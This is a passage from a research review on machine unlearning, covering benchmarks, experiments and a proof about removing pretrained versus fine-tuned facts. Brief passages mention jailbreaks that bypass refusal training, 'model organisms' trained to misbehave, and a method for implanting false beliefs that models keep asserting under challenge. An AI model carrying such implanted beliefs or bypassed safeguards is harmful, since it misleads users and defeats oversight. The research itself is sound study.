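| Mixed facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |

For a similar loss of general ability, unlearning lowered scores on reworded questions less for the frequent facts than for the rare ones. When unlearning did stop the model from giving the answer to a frequent fact, the model still scored 99% or above on a true-or-false version of the question, while its true-or-false scores for rare facts fell further. Good settings were hard to find, and during tuning the model collapsed more often than it forgot the intended facts.

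The counts are only a rough guide to how often the model encountered a fact. *Othello* is in the rare set of books, with a count of 128, because the search used the play's full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*. The model must have been trained on far more than 128 statements that Shakespeare wrote *Othello*. Errors like this would tend to shrink the difference between the two sets, so they are unlikely to have created it.

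A more serious problem is that frequent facts also tend to have more connections to other facts. China appears in many more contexts than Aruba, and a model could work out that Beijing is China's capital from many other things it has learned. This test can't show whether the repetition or the connections made the frequent facts harder to unlearn.

The explanation may also lie partly inside the model. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) criticizes earlier work, including Krishnan and colleagues', for seeking the causes of difficulty mainly in the data. It proposes a score that separates easy forget sets from hard ones before unlearning begins, based on the parts of the network involved in each example.

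### Rare and popular facts in UNLamb

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), the team that built DUET, also created UNLamb, a separate benchmark for the effect of popularity. In *The Silence of the Facts*, they ranked 11,600 questions about real facts by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects, then tried to remove the least popular or the most popular 5%, 10% or 15%.

In UNLamb, Borisiuk and colleagues first fine-tuned every model on all the questions with LoRA, so it does not test only pretrained facts. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B had a ROUGE-L score of 0.54 on the most popular 15% of the facts and 0.05 on the least popular 15%. The model therefore seems to have learned many of the popular facts in pretraining and most of the less popular ones in fine-tuning. This makes UNLamb a rough comparison of injected and pretrained facts, all of them real.

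The table shows ROUGE-L scores for Llama-3.1-8B when the target was 10% of the facts.

| Method | Rare facts to remove | Retained facts | Popular facts to remove | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
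| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Gradient ascent and NPO, run with the same settings on popular and rare facts, lowered scores on the popular ones much more. Only gradient difference and RMU had less effect on popular facts, yet Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove.

Their conclusion fits better with the collateral damage from gradient ascent. For every point that gradient ascent took off the target score, the score on retained facts fell by about 0.4 points when the target was rare and about 0.7 when it was popular. Under NPO, the loss was just under 0.3 points in both cases. So even when judged by collateral damage, popular facts were harder to remove with gradient ascent but not with NPO. Damage outside the benchmark was small, with MMLU scores falling by about two points at most.

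Gemma-7B behaved more as Borisiuk and colleagues expected. Gradient ascent lowered its score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but its score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. The starting score of 0.46 shows that fine-tuning had taught Gemma only some of the rare facts, and weakly learned facts may be easier to remove whether they come from fine-tuning or pretraining.

The results also depend heavily on the learning rate. When gradient ascent targeted 15% of the facts, doubling the rate from 0.00001 to 0.00002 took Llama from forgetting almost nothing to forgetting almost everything. Its score fell from 0.94 to 0.02 on the rare facts and from 0.99 to 0.04 on the retained facts.

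### A reference model for pretrained facts

In these tests on real facts, popular subjects differ from obscure ones in many ways besides frequency. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in Hubble by randomly assigning each biography, chat, book passage and test question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the pretraining data. One set of biographies consists of templates filled with details such as a birthplace, university and email address. A biography in this set describes Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix.

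Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For every combination, they trained a perturbed model on data containing the planted texts and a standard model on data without them. The other documents and their order were almost the same. Before training, they deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the planted texts, so that the standard models would not learn the planted texts by accident.

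The planted texts make up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and they did not reduce the models' general abilities. Wei and colleagues also trained models with only one type of planted text, such as private information, to check whether the types interfered with one another. Each of these models behaved like the model trained on all the types when tested on its own type of text.

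The standard model was never trained on Dora Sloan's biography, so it can serve as a reference model for pretrained facts about her. But it also was not trained on the planted texts outside the forget set. Wei and colleagues therefore define their target as a model that matches the standard model on the forget set and the perturbed model on everything else.

This solution takes a lot of computation. The project used 200,000 GPU hours, and even its larger corpus is a thirtieth the size of the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3. The amount of other text matters, because texts planted the same number of times left a weaker trace in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion.

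### Removing the planted biographies

Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. They took biographies that appeared 256 times in the data, put half of them in the forget set, and used the other half to measure collateral damage. They did the same with passages from little-known books.

The researchers tried RMU, representation rerouting and SatImp. Representation rerouting pushes the model's activations on the forget set away from their original direction. SatImp is a variant of gradient ascent that weights some tokens more than others. All three methods used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, and the researchers searched over many settings for each.

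None of the methods reached the target, though SatImp came closest. They all moved the model closer to the standard model on the forget set, but they also damaged its memory of the planted texts it was supposed to keep. The overall pattern was the same when Wei and colleagues used those texts as the retain set, although RMU and representation rerouting performed worse.

Ma and colleagues had found similar damage among TOFU's invented authors, whom the model learned about in fine-tuning. The people in Hubble were in the pretraining data, so damage to knowledge of similar people is not specific to fine-tuning. A better explanation may be that the biographies in each set follow a common template. The Hubble test can't show whether frequent facts are harder to remove, because every text in the forget set had the same number of copies.

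A newer method, *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), has removed the planted biographies almost completely. It first finds the tokens in the forget set to which the model gives the lowest probability, mostly names, dates and other specific details. At those positions, it deletes the memorized token from the model's own predictions and trains the model to match what is left. At all other positions, it trains the model to keep its original predictions, so it needs no retain set.

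On the biographies, unlearning reduced the overlap between the model's continuation and the original text from 1.000 to 0.113, close to the standard model's 0.119. MMLU accuracy barely changed, going from 50.1% to 51.2%. Unlearning can therefore stop a model from reproducing pretrained facts, even after 256 repetitions of them in training.

However, Hu and colleagues used only MMLU to measure collateral damage on Hubble. The methods Wei and colleagues tried had failed on the planted texts the model was supposed to keep, and the SHRED results don't include a score for those texts. Hu and colleagues also didn't run a retraining test on the Hubble model, so some of the biographies may still be in its weights.

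### Facts from early and late in pretraining

To study the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion weights each, using 100 billion tokens per model. The planted texts appeared only in the first or second half of pretraining for two of the models, and only in one quarter for the other four.

When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no sign of having memorized them. Earlier saved versions did, so the model had learned the texts and then lost them. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the final model could reproduce more of them than a model trained on them throughout.

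If larger models behave the same way, the pretrained facts that a finished model can recall are mostly those it encountered late or kept encountering. Choosing unlearning targets by checking what a model can answer, as *RWKU* did, therefore selects facts that have already survived much further training. The facts about TOFU's fictional authors have not been through this selection, because unlearning begins as soon as the model has learned them.

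This might be one reason why pretrained facts seem harder to unlearn, but Wei and colleagues did not apply unlearning to these six models. Their results show how timing affects what a model retains, and a text that is retained well is not necessarily hard to unlearn. The models are public, so other researchers could remove the same texts from the early and late versions and compare the results, provided the early versions had not already lost the texts.

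### Noise planted in a larger model

Pretraining a model for every experiment is expensive, so Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments within a single pretraining run in *Train Once, Answer All*. They retrained versions of the open model OLMo 2, with up to 2.7 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens and modified 1.8% of the data. In one experiment, they planted texts about fictional entities and adjusted the frequency of these texts every 1,000 steps to keep the model's learning close to plan. By the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion weights correctly answered 25% of the questions about these entities.

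In another experiment, they added random noise to the embeddings of some training sequences. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Each sequence had its own noise, which appeared once in training. The noise has no meaning, but training on it leaves a faint trace in the weights. In November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues used the 2.7-billion-weight model to test whether unlearning could erase such traces.

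To detect a trace, they calculate the gradient $\nabla$ of the loss with respect to the clean embeddings and compare its direction with the noise $\xi$:

$$I = -\frac{\langle \nabla, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon \lVert \nabla \rVert}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never trained on this noise, $I$ follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of zero. Training on the noise tends to make $I$ positive. Over $n$ sequences, the detectability is

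$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi(I_i) - 1$$

where $\Phi(I)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $I$. If $I$ were 1 for every sequence, $\Phi(I)$ would be 0.84 and the detectability would be 0.68. A detectability of zero means that the noise has left no measurable trace. Because the right result follows from probability theory, the test needs no reference model.

Shkabrii and colleagues tried to remove the traces of 48 sequences. Their method, PINT, trains the model to minimize the information that its activations on the forget set carry about the next token. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, compared with 63% for the best of six other methods. They define utility as the original model's perplexity on ordinary text divided by the unlearned model's. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and it rose by about 10%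 with PINT and 59% with the best other method.

Even a sequence seen once in pretraining can therefore leave a trace that most methods can't remove without major drawbacks. This gap between PINT and the other methods was the largest in Shkabrii and colleagues' eight tests. But the noise test also measures forgetting in a different and probably stricter way, so the gap may have little to do with pretraining.

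Noise is also a poor substitute for a fact, because nobody can ask the model about it and it is unrelated to the text around it. All 48 sequences came from the last tenth of pretraining, where the traces are strongest. The test provides little evidence about facts that a model encountered early and often.

### The missing comparison

None of these unlearning experiments compares planted facts with the same facts added by fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues provide the closest available evidence. They applied the same methods to facts about invented authors from TOFU, learned in fine-tuning, and to biographies of invented people from Hubble, learned in pretraining. The table shows how much of the targeted material remained after unlearning, on a scale from 0 to 1.

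| Method | TOFU's authors (fine-tuning) | Hubble's biographies (pretraining) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.181 | 0.394 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000 | 0.988 |
| NPO with a retain set | 0.294 | 0.964 |
| SimNPO with a retain set | 0.663 | 0.835 |
| RMU | 0.823 | 0.850 |
| SHRED | 0.055 | 0.113 |

Every method left more of the pretrained material, as we would expect if timing matters for invented facts too. But the two columns use different measures. TOFU's is the probability of the correct answer, and Hubble's is the overlap in wording with the original text. The TOFU model has 1 billion weights and the Hubble model has 8 billion. The Hubble biographies also appeared 256 times in training, while the original TOFU recipe uses each question-answer pair five times.

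The settings may also matter. Gradient difference left the Hubble model's MMLU accuracy unchanged at 50%, so it may have been too weak to affect anything. On RWKU's celebrities, the same method reduced the score on the target from 80.1 to 9.2 and the model's general ability from 63.5 to 28.0. A stronger version would presumably have removed more of the Hubble biographies, but also some other knowledge.

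Another partial match is an experiment by Shkabrii and colleagues, which used invented people with nearly the same design as those of Krishnan and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about 1,024 of these people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while preserving their university majors. PINT brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing and kept accuracy on the majors at 97%. RMU also removed the occupations, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%.

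Krishnan and colleagues found that facts could survive in biographies after the model stopped answering questions about them. Shkabrii and colleagues' fine-tuned model had learned its facts only as answers to questions, so there was no second form of text in which to look for them. Real pretrained facts appear in news stories, lists, conversations and many other forms, and an unlearning method usually trains on only a few of these. This difference could make pretrained facts harder to remove even if it didn't matter when the model learned them.

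Researchers could make a proper comparison without a new pretraining run. They could fine-tune Hubble's standard model on the planted biographies until it recalled them as well as the perturbed model does, then apply the same unlearning methods to both. The content, wording and architecture would match, and only the stage of training at which the models learned the biographies would differ. Bordt and Pawelczyk's models would allow a similar comparison with real text, because their pretraining data included the news articles that MUSE adds by fine-tuning.

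## How injected facts are stored

The usual explanation for why injected facts seem easier to remove is that fine-tuning stores them "shallowly". Roger, for example, finds more support for it than for isolation as the reason why the random birthdays did not come back after retraining. But "shallow" is vague, and could mean any of the following:

- The change in the weights is small or simple.
- The change affects only a few layers.
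- The fact has few links to the model's other knowledge.
- The model can recall the fact only in the wording that taught it.
- Later training on something unrelated soon erases the fact.

Researchers can check each of these without running an unlearning method. They need this separate evidence because shallowness can't explain why a fact was easy to remove if easy removal is the only sign that the fact was shallow.

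### Where the idea comes from

The idea came from research on abilities rather than facts. Developers fine-tune chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get the model to comply anyway, so the fine-tuning must have left the harmful ability in place. In 2023, researchers studied this in controlled settings where they could follow what happened inside the network. They described fine-tuning as a thin layer on top of the model's existing abilities that mostly affects when the model uses them.

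This helps explain why pretrained facts come back after unlearning, since most unlearning methods are forms of fine-tuning. It explains less about injected facts. Nothing in the pretrained model indicated that Aidan Li was born in 1965, so fine-tuning had to store that date somewhere in the weights rather than just redirect an existing ability.

### The size of the change

Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences changes the weights far less than pretraining on trillions of tokens does, but pretraining teaches so many facts that each presumably accounts for only a tiny part of the total change. A fair comparison would be between one injected fact and one pretrained fact, but nobody can isolate the weight change that taught a model, for example, that Paris is in France.

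There is better evidence that the change is simple. LoRA limits it to a low rank by design, and Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, note that weight changes are often low-rank in practice. For an input $x$, a layer with a LoRA update produces

$$Wx = W_0x + B(Ax)$$

If $Ax$ is zero, the fine-tuning has no effect on the input $x$. With a rank of 8 and an input of 4,096 numbers, $Ax$ is zero along at least 4,088 of the 4,096 independent directions. An unlearning method that cancelled the response along the remaining directions could remove the injected facts while barely affecting most other inputs.

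That may partly explain why Borisiuk and colleagues found facts easier to remove after LoRA fine-tuning than after full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. But they measured removal and did not test whether the rank of the update caused the difference. Experiments with synthetic documents show that a low-rank update can also store a fact that the model uses widely and keeps asserting when challenged.

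### Which layers store the fact

Feng and colleagues looked for injected facts directly in the weights of OLMo-7B. They fine-tuned the model on invented statements like "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then tested whether it could name the language spoken in John Doe's city. To find out which parts of the network stored the new fact, they estimated how much the model would improve if one part received its fine-tuned weights and everything else kept its original ones. For a component $C$, the score is

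$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

where $R$ measures how well the original model answers, such as the log-probability of "Japanese", and $W'_C$ is the fine-tuned version of the component's weights $W_C$. This measures storage without any unlearning.

The researchers found useful changes in both early and late layers. To confirm this, they repeated the fine-tuning with either the first 24 layers or the last 8 frozen. They also ran the experiment with another kind of fact, such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", and asked who is the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. The table shows the average rank of the correct answer among the possible answers, with 0 the best.

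| Frozen layers | "John Doe lives in Tokyo" | Language of John Doe's city | "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" | Mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts perfectly whichever group of layers the researchers froze, so neither group is essential for storing them. But where a fact is stored affects what the model can do with it. To work out the language, the model has to recall that the temple is in Tokyo early enough for later layers to turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". A new fact about Tokyo's mayor is useful only in the later layers, because the model first has to work out that the temple is in Tokyo. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't indicate which question will follow, and the facts end up in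 both groups of layers.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, also found more than one route to an injected fact, using a different technique. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, on about 10,000 templated examples of which actors appeared together in which films. They then ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights for certain words in the sentence. Using the fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last word before the answer nearly restored full performance. Using them everywhere except those two points left accuracy close to zero.

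Nief and colleagues infer that the model can retrieve the fact in two ways. It can add information about the co-star to its internal representation of the actor while processing the name, or it can look up the information just before answering. In some models and sentences, one of these routes was enough. The researchers traced the late lookup partly to the feedforward networks in the final layers, which process each token separately.

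Earlier research on pretrained facts found that models add information to a name as they process it. Feng and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with studies of pretrained models. The evidence therefore does not suggest that injected facts occupy an unusual or narrow part of the network. But neither team compared the same facts learned at both stages, so injected and pretrained facts could still differ in how strongly or redundantly the network stores them.

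Nief and colleagues also varied whether the people and films were real. They found similar results for real actors in invented films, invented actors in invented films, and real actors assigned to the wrong real films. All of these facts came from fine-tuning, so at least by this measure, invented content is not stored differently from real content learned at the same stage. The two routes were weaker when Gemma learned from Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, but the fine-tuned weights for the name and the last word together still came close to full performance.

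### Links to other knowledge

The question about John Doe's city also shows that a model can immediately combine an injected fact with pretrained knowledge. The model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and used what it already knew about Tokyo to connect him with Japanese, without being trained on that connection.

Feng and colleagues think that, during pretraining, models develop mechanisms for inferring the consequences of new facts by encountering the consequences of facts they have already learned. To test this, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned an animal to each city. If the animal for Tokyo is the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo-7B on sets of facts and implications in different orders, then fine-tuned it on "dax" facts about new people. The model inferred the new "wug" facts much better if the original facts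 had come before their implications, or mixed in with them, than if all the implications had come first, although it had learned the training statements in every case.

A model can therefore draw inferences from an injected fact using connections it built long before. But such inferences are unreliable. Feng and colleagues often saw them only at certain learning rates, and a model that learns a relation in one direction often can't recall it in the other. Nief and colleagues also cite research on knowledge editing (deliberately changing particular facts in a model), which found that similar updates fail to carry over to other contexts.

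A model may be able to connect an injected fact to other knowledge without being able to infer the fact from that knowledge. For example, it can use the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo to connect him to Japanese, but if it loses that fact, nothing else in its training would let it work out where he lives. By contrast, it might infer a real politician's city from their office, party branch or news coverage. Most injected facts probably have fewer links from which they could be inferred than pretrained facts about well-known people, but that is because little text about them exists, and the same would be true of invented people in the pretraining data.

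Facts that a model can recall also vary in how well they support further inferences. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model generalize, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. How easily a linear method can extract a fact before fine-tuning is a better predictor of whether the fact is active than how well the model recalls it. A benchmark that selects pretrained facts as targets by testing recall would therefore not reveal which ones are inert.

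### Facts taught through thousands of documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against shallow storage as a general rule. Slocum and colleagues tried to make models treat false statements as true. For each statement, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, and a language model then produced 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

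Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false statements in this way, usually one per model. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as a claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted recent events, technical details or, in the most extreme cases, basic science. They compared the method with stating the claims in the prompt and with AlphaEdit, a technique for making targeted changes to a model's weights.

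One set of tests measured how widely the model used the new information. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the synthetic documents usually gave answers consistent with the false claim, except when the claim was blatantly wrong. Prompting also worked, but AlphaEdit mostly did not.

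Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the model would stand by the claims when challenged. They told it that its latest fine-tuning had taught it something false and that it should answer from first principles. They asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The model often dropped claims that came from a prompt, but it kept most of those from synthetic documents. Longer reasoning also made little difference. When Qwen3-32B reasoned about the cake, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F, so fine-tuning had changed its answer without erasing what it had learned in pretraining.

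Slocum and colleagues also examined the model's activations with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false statements in Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes to detect the false ones. These probes identified most of the false statements, but missed all of those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

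Of these, the claims about later events are closest to the facts in TOFU, because nothing in pretraining contradicts them. The probes could not tell these claims apart from real knowledge. Where the probes did find a difference, they may have picked up on something other than whether the model treated the claim as false. For example, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

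Fine-tuning can therefore store facts deeply in several of the senses above, even through a low-rank update. It is less clear whether it usually does so in unlearning benchmarks. TOFU uses 20 question-answer pairs for each author, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for a single claim. They compared these documents with paraphrases of one description and found that variety was a major reason the claims generalized so well. They also challenged the claims in conversation, without changing the weights, so a fact that the model keeps asserting when challenged could still be removed by gradient ascent.

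### Dependence on wording

A model that has learned a fact in one sentence may be unable to recall it in another. This also happens with facts learned in pretraining, so it is not necessarily a sign of shallow fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. The models had memorized the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but they answered almost none of the test questions correctly. This was true even for a model with about 7,000 weights for each of 100,000 people, after 1,350 exposures to each person. Adding varied versions of the biographies to the pretraining data improved the answers.

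*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, by Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, tested how the wording used to teach injected facts affects unlearning. The facts came from Eval-DU+, which has 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people, and TOFU+, an extended version of TOFU. The researchers taught the same facts in one wording each, in three paraphrases, or in paragraphs that combined many facts about one person. Fine-tuning could change all the weights.

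They then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts from Eval-DU+, or all 40 facts about two authors from TOFU+. One method was gradient ascent. The other was to train a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtract the resulting change:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta - \alpha(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights before unlearning, $\theta_{\text{overfit}}$ for the weights of the copy, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the unlearning. Wu and colleagues tried each method with three kinds of forget set: the original training text, one new wording of each fact, and several new wordings of each.

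They increased the strength of unlearning step by step and compared how fast the model lost the targeted facts and other facts. Their normalized score is 0.5 if both decline at the same rate and 1 if the targets disappear with no other loss. The table shows this score, averaged over the six combinations of method and forget set. It also shows recall, the probability the model gave to the correct answer in an unfamiliar wording before unlearning.

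| Model and facts | Recall: one wording | Recall: paraphrases | Recall: paragraphs | Unlearning: one wording | Unlearning: paraphrases | Unlearning: paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, Eval-DU+ | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

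Paraphrased facts were slightly easier to remove without other losses than facts taught in one wording. Wu and colleagues report that paraphrasing was at least as good in 44 of 48 comparisons. If shallow storage made facts easy to remove, the opposite should have happened, because when facts were taught in one wording, the model had more trouble recalling them in any other form.

That count overstates the effect. Half of the comparisons use an unnormalized score, which favored paraphrasing every time but also magnifies any advantage for models that knew more before unlearning. On the normalized score, the average gain from paraphrasing was only about 0.03, and for Llama-3-8B a single wording did better in half of cases. The paraphrased set also contained more text about each fact, so the varied wording may not have been the only cause. The safest conclusion is that better recall in new wordings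 did not make facts harder to remove.

This may be because a model trained on several wordings of a fact has to store something the wordings share, which an unlearning method can then target using any of them. A model trained on one sentence may store much of the sentence itself, so unlearning with a different wording would affect only part of what was stored.

### Facts that share a paragraph

The paragraphs had a larger effect than the paraphrases. The model recalled these facts in a new wording about as well as those it had learned from single sentences, so by this measure it had learned them equally deeply. But in Eval-DU+, the average unlearning score was 0.08 to 0.11 lower than for single sentences, depending on the model. The score was close to 0.5, which means that unlearning removed the targeted facts and the facts it was meant to keep at almost the same rate.

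Wu and colleagues suspected that the problem came from mixing target and retained facts in one text. When they removed everything about 12 people instead of 100 scattered facts, so that each paragraph contained only target facts or only retained facts, scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13. Putting each fact in its own sentence within a paragraph raised the scores for scattered facts by 0.09 to 0.14. In TOFU+, where the targets were whole authors, paragraphs worked no worse than single question-answer pairs.

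Models mostly learn real facts from text that mixes several facts together. A news article might give a politician's home town, voting record and medical condition in one paragraph, and an unlearning request might concern only the medical condition. This mixing may explain part of the gap between TOFU and real requests, and a benchmark could imitate it in fine-tuning. Pretraining text also states well-known facts in many wordings, which might make them slightly easier to remove. Wu and colleagues did not test pretrained facts, although they taught Eval-DU+ with the same next-token objective as pretraining.

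### Loss under unrelated training

Roger has suggested that unrelated fine-tuning could probably remove the random birthdays. Of the meanings of "shallow", "removable by unrelated fine-tuning" is the closest to "easy to remove", so it explains the least about why a fact is easy to remove. However, unrelated fine-tuning does test a fact's durability without needing a forget set.

Most of the evidence is about behaviors rather than facts. Safety researchers often build "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can practice detecting or correcting the problem. Many of these models stop misbehaving after training on a harmless, unrelated task, such as talking like a pirate. In experiments with 15 bad behaviors in Llama-8B, those taught through LoRA were much more fragile than those taught through full fine-tuning, and raising the LoRA rank narrowed the gap.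 When the bad behavior was taught with the more robust recipes, pirate training had reduced it by only about 25% by the time the model's math performance had dropped by 10%.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues) investigates a related concern, that behaviors added after pretraining are unrealistically easy for researchers to find inside the model. A comment on Cloud and Slocum's *Narrow Finetuning Is Different* (2025) reports a more direct comparison of timing. Researchers trained one model from scratch on a toy task and fine-tuned another, and the result was more fragile after fine-tuning. This fits Roger's view, but it was a rough check.

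Facts may be more durable than behaviors. The researchers who ran the pirate experiments also trained Llama-8B on the questions and answers of the MMLU exam, then put it through pirate training with all its weights free to change. The model forgot very little. At a higher learning rate it forgot more, but still kept most of what it had learned. The researchers suggest that memorizing answers may require only small changes to the weights, which later training could leave undisturbed. If so, a small change would make a fact more durable under unrelated training. Still, MMLU is an imperfect substitute for random birthdays, because the model had learned some of the answers in pretraining.

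Models can also lose facts learned in pretraining. The Hubble models lost the texts planted only in the first quarter of pretraining over the roughly 75 billion tokens of other text that followed. That is far more text than any of these fine-tuning experiments used, so the result doesn't show whether a pretrained fact would outlast an injected one under the same amount of unrelated training.

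## Mathematical arguments and the order of training

To support their forgetting curves, Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, removing a pretrained fact must damage other knowledge, while removing an injected one need not. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the order of training affects the result of unlearning. In most of their experiments, the material a model had learned last was the slowest to remove, so the two papers seem at first to contradict each other.

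### A proof that removing pretrained facts has a cost

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the pretrained model. Chew and colleagues use two scores that depend on the weights, $s_{\text{target}}$ for knowledge of the concepts to remove and $s_{\text{heldout}}$ for knowledge of the concepts to keep. Each score could be, for example, the average log-probability of the correct answers. Unlearning produces new weights $\theta_u$ and succeeds if $s_{\text{target}}(\theta_u) \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. The drop in the held-out score, $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_u)$, measures how much knowledge of the concepts to keep was lost.

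Part I of the proof covers injected facts. Fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. The original model had not learned the injected facts, so its target score was already below the threshold. Subtracting $\Delta$ restores $\theta_0$, which meets the criterion with no loss in retention.

Part II covers pretrained facts. The original model has already learned these, so its target score has to fall by some amount $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$, which is greater than zero. The retention cost is then at least

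$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0$$

The constants $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ come from three assumptions about what happens when the weights move a distance $d$ from $\theta_0$, within some neighborhood of it:

- The target score changes by at most $Kd$.
- The held-out score has little room to improve. Its gradient at $\theta_0$ has length at most $\varepsilon_0$, so to a first approximation the score can rise by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$.
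- Whatever the direction of the move, the held-out score ends up at least $\mu d^2/2$ below what its gradient predicts, where $\mu$ is positive.

Chew and colleagues also require that $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/(2K)$. The proof then takes three steps. By the first assumption, lowering the target score by $\gamma$ requires a move of at least

$$d \ge \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

The other two assumptions limit what such a move does to the held-out score:

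$$\text{retention cost} \ge \frac{\mu d^2}{2} - \varepsilon_0 d = d\left(\frac{\mu d}{2} - \varepsilon_0\right)$$

The extra requirement makes the bracket positive for every $d \ge \gamma/K$. Both factors grow with $d$, so the right-hand side is smallest at $d = \gamma/K$, and substituting that value gives the bound.

Suppose $K = 2$, $\mu = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$. The weights must then move by at least 0.5. The penalty for this move is 0.125, offset by a gain of at most 0.05, so the held-out score drops by at least 0.075. If the scores are average log-probabilities, the typical probability of a correct answer about the target falls to 37% of its original value, while that of a held-out answer falls by at least 7%. Doubling $\gamma$ raises the minimum drop in the held-out score to 0.4, more than five times as much. These numbers are only illustrative, since Chew and colleagues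 do not estimate the constants for any real model.

### Going back to the original weights

Part I shows that a perfect solution exists, but an unlearning method may not find it. Gradient ascent and NPO start from the fine-tuned weights and are given no information about where $\theta_0$ is. Rezaei and colleagues tested several methods on removing 10% of TOFU's invented authors from OLMo-2-7B. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the model's answer was closest to the true answer, one of several wrong answers or the reference model's answer. The reference model's answer was closest for only 30% of questions after NPO, 23% after gradient difference and 8% after RMU. The weights from before fine-tuning were available, but none of these methods uses them.

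Part I also assigns no cost to losing the other 180 authors, because it measures the cost from $\theta_0$, and a model with those weights had never learned about them. The cost would be very high if it were measured from the fine-tuned model, with the retained authors among the held-out concepts. If the three assumptions were made about the fine-tuned weights instead of $\theta_0$, the same proof would give a positive minimum cost for injected facts. The contrast between the two parts therefore depends partly on the choice of starting point.

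Rezaei and colleagues avoid this problem by fine-tuning a saved earlier version of the model on the forget set alone, then subtracting the resulting weight change from the final model. With the version saved just before the TOFU training, the reference model's answer was the closest match for 42% of questions. A version from nearly 300 billion tokens earlier did about as well, at 44%, but one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier reached only 31%.

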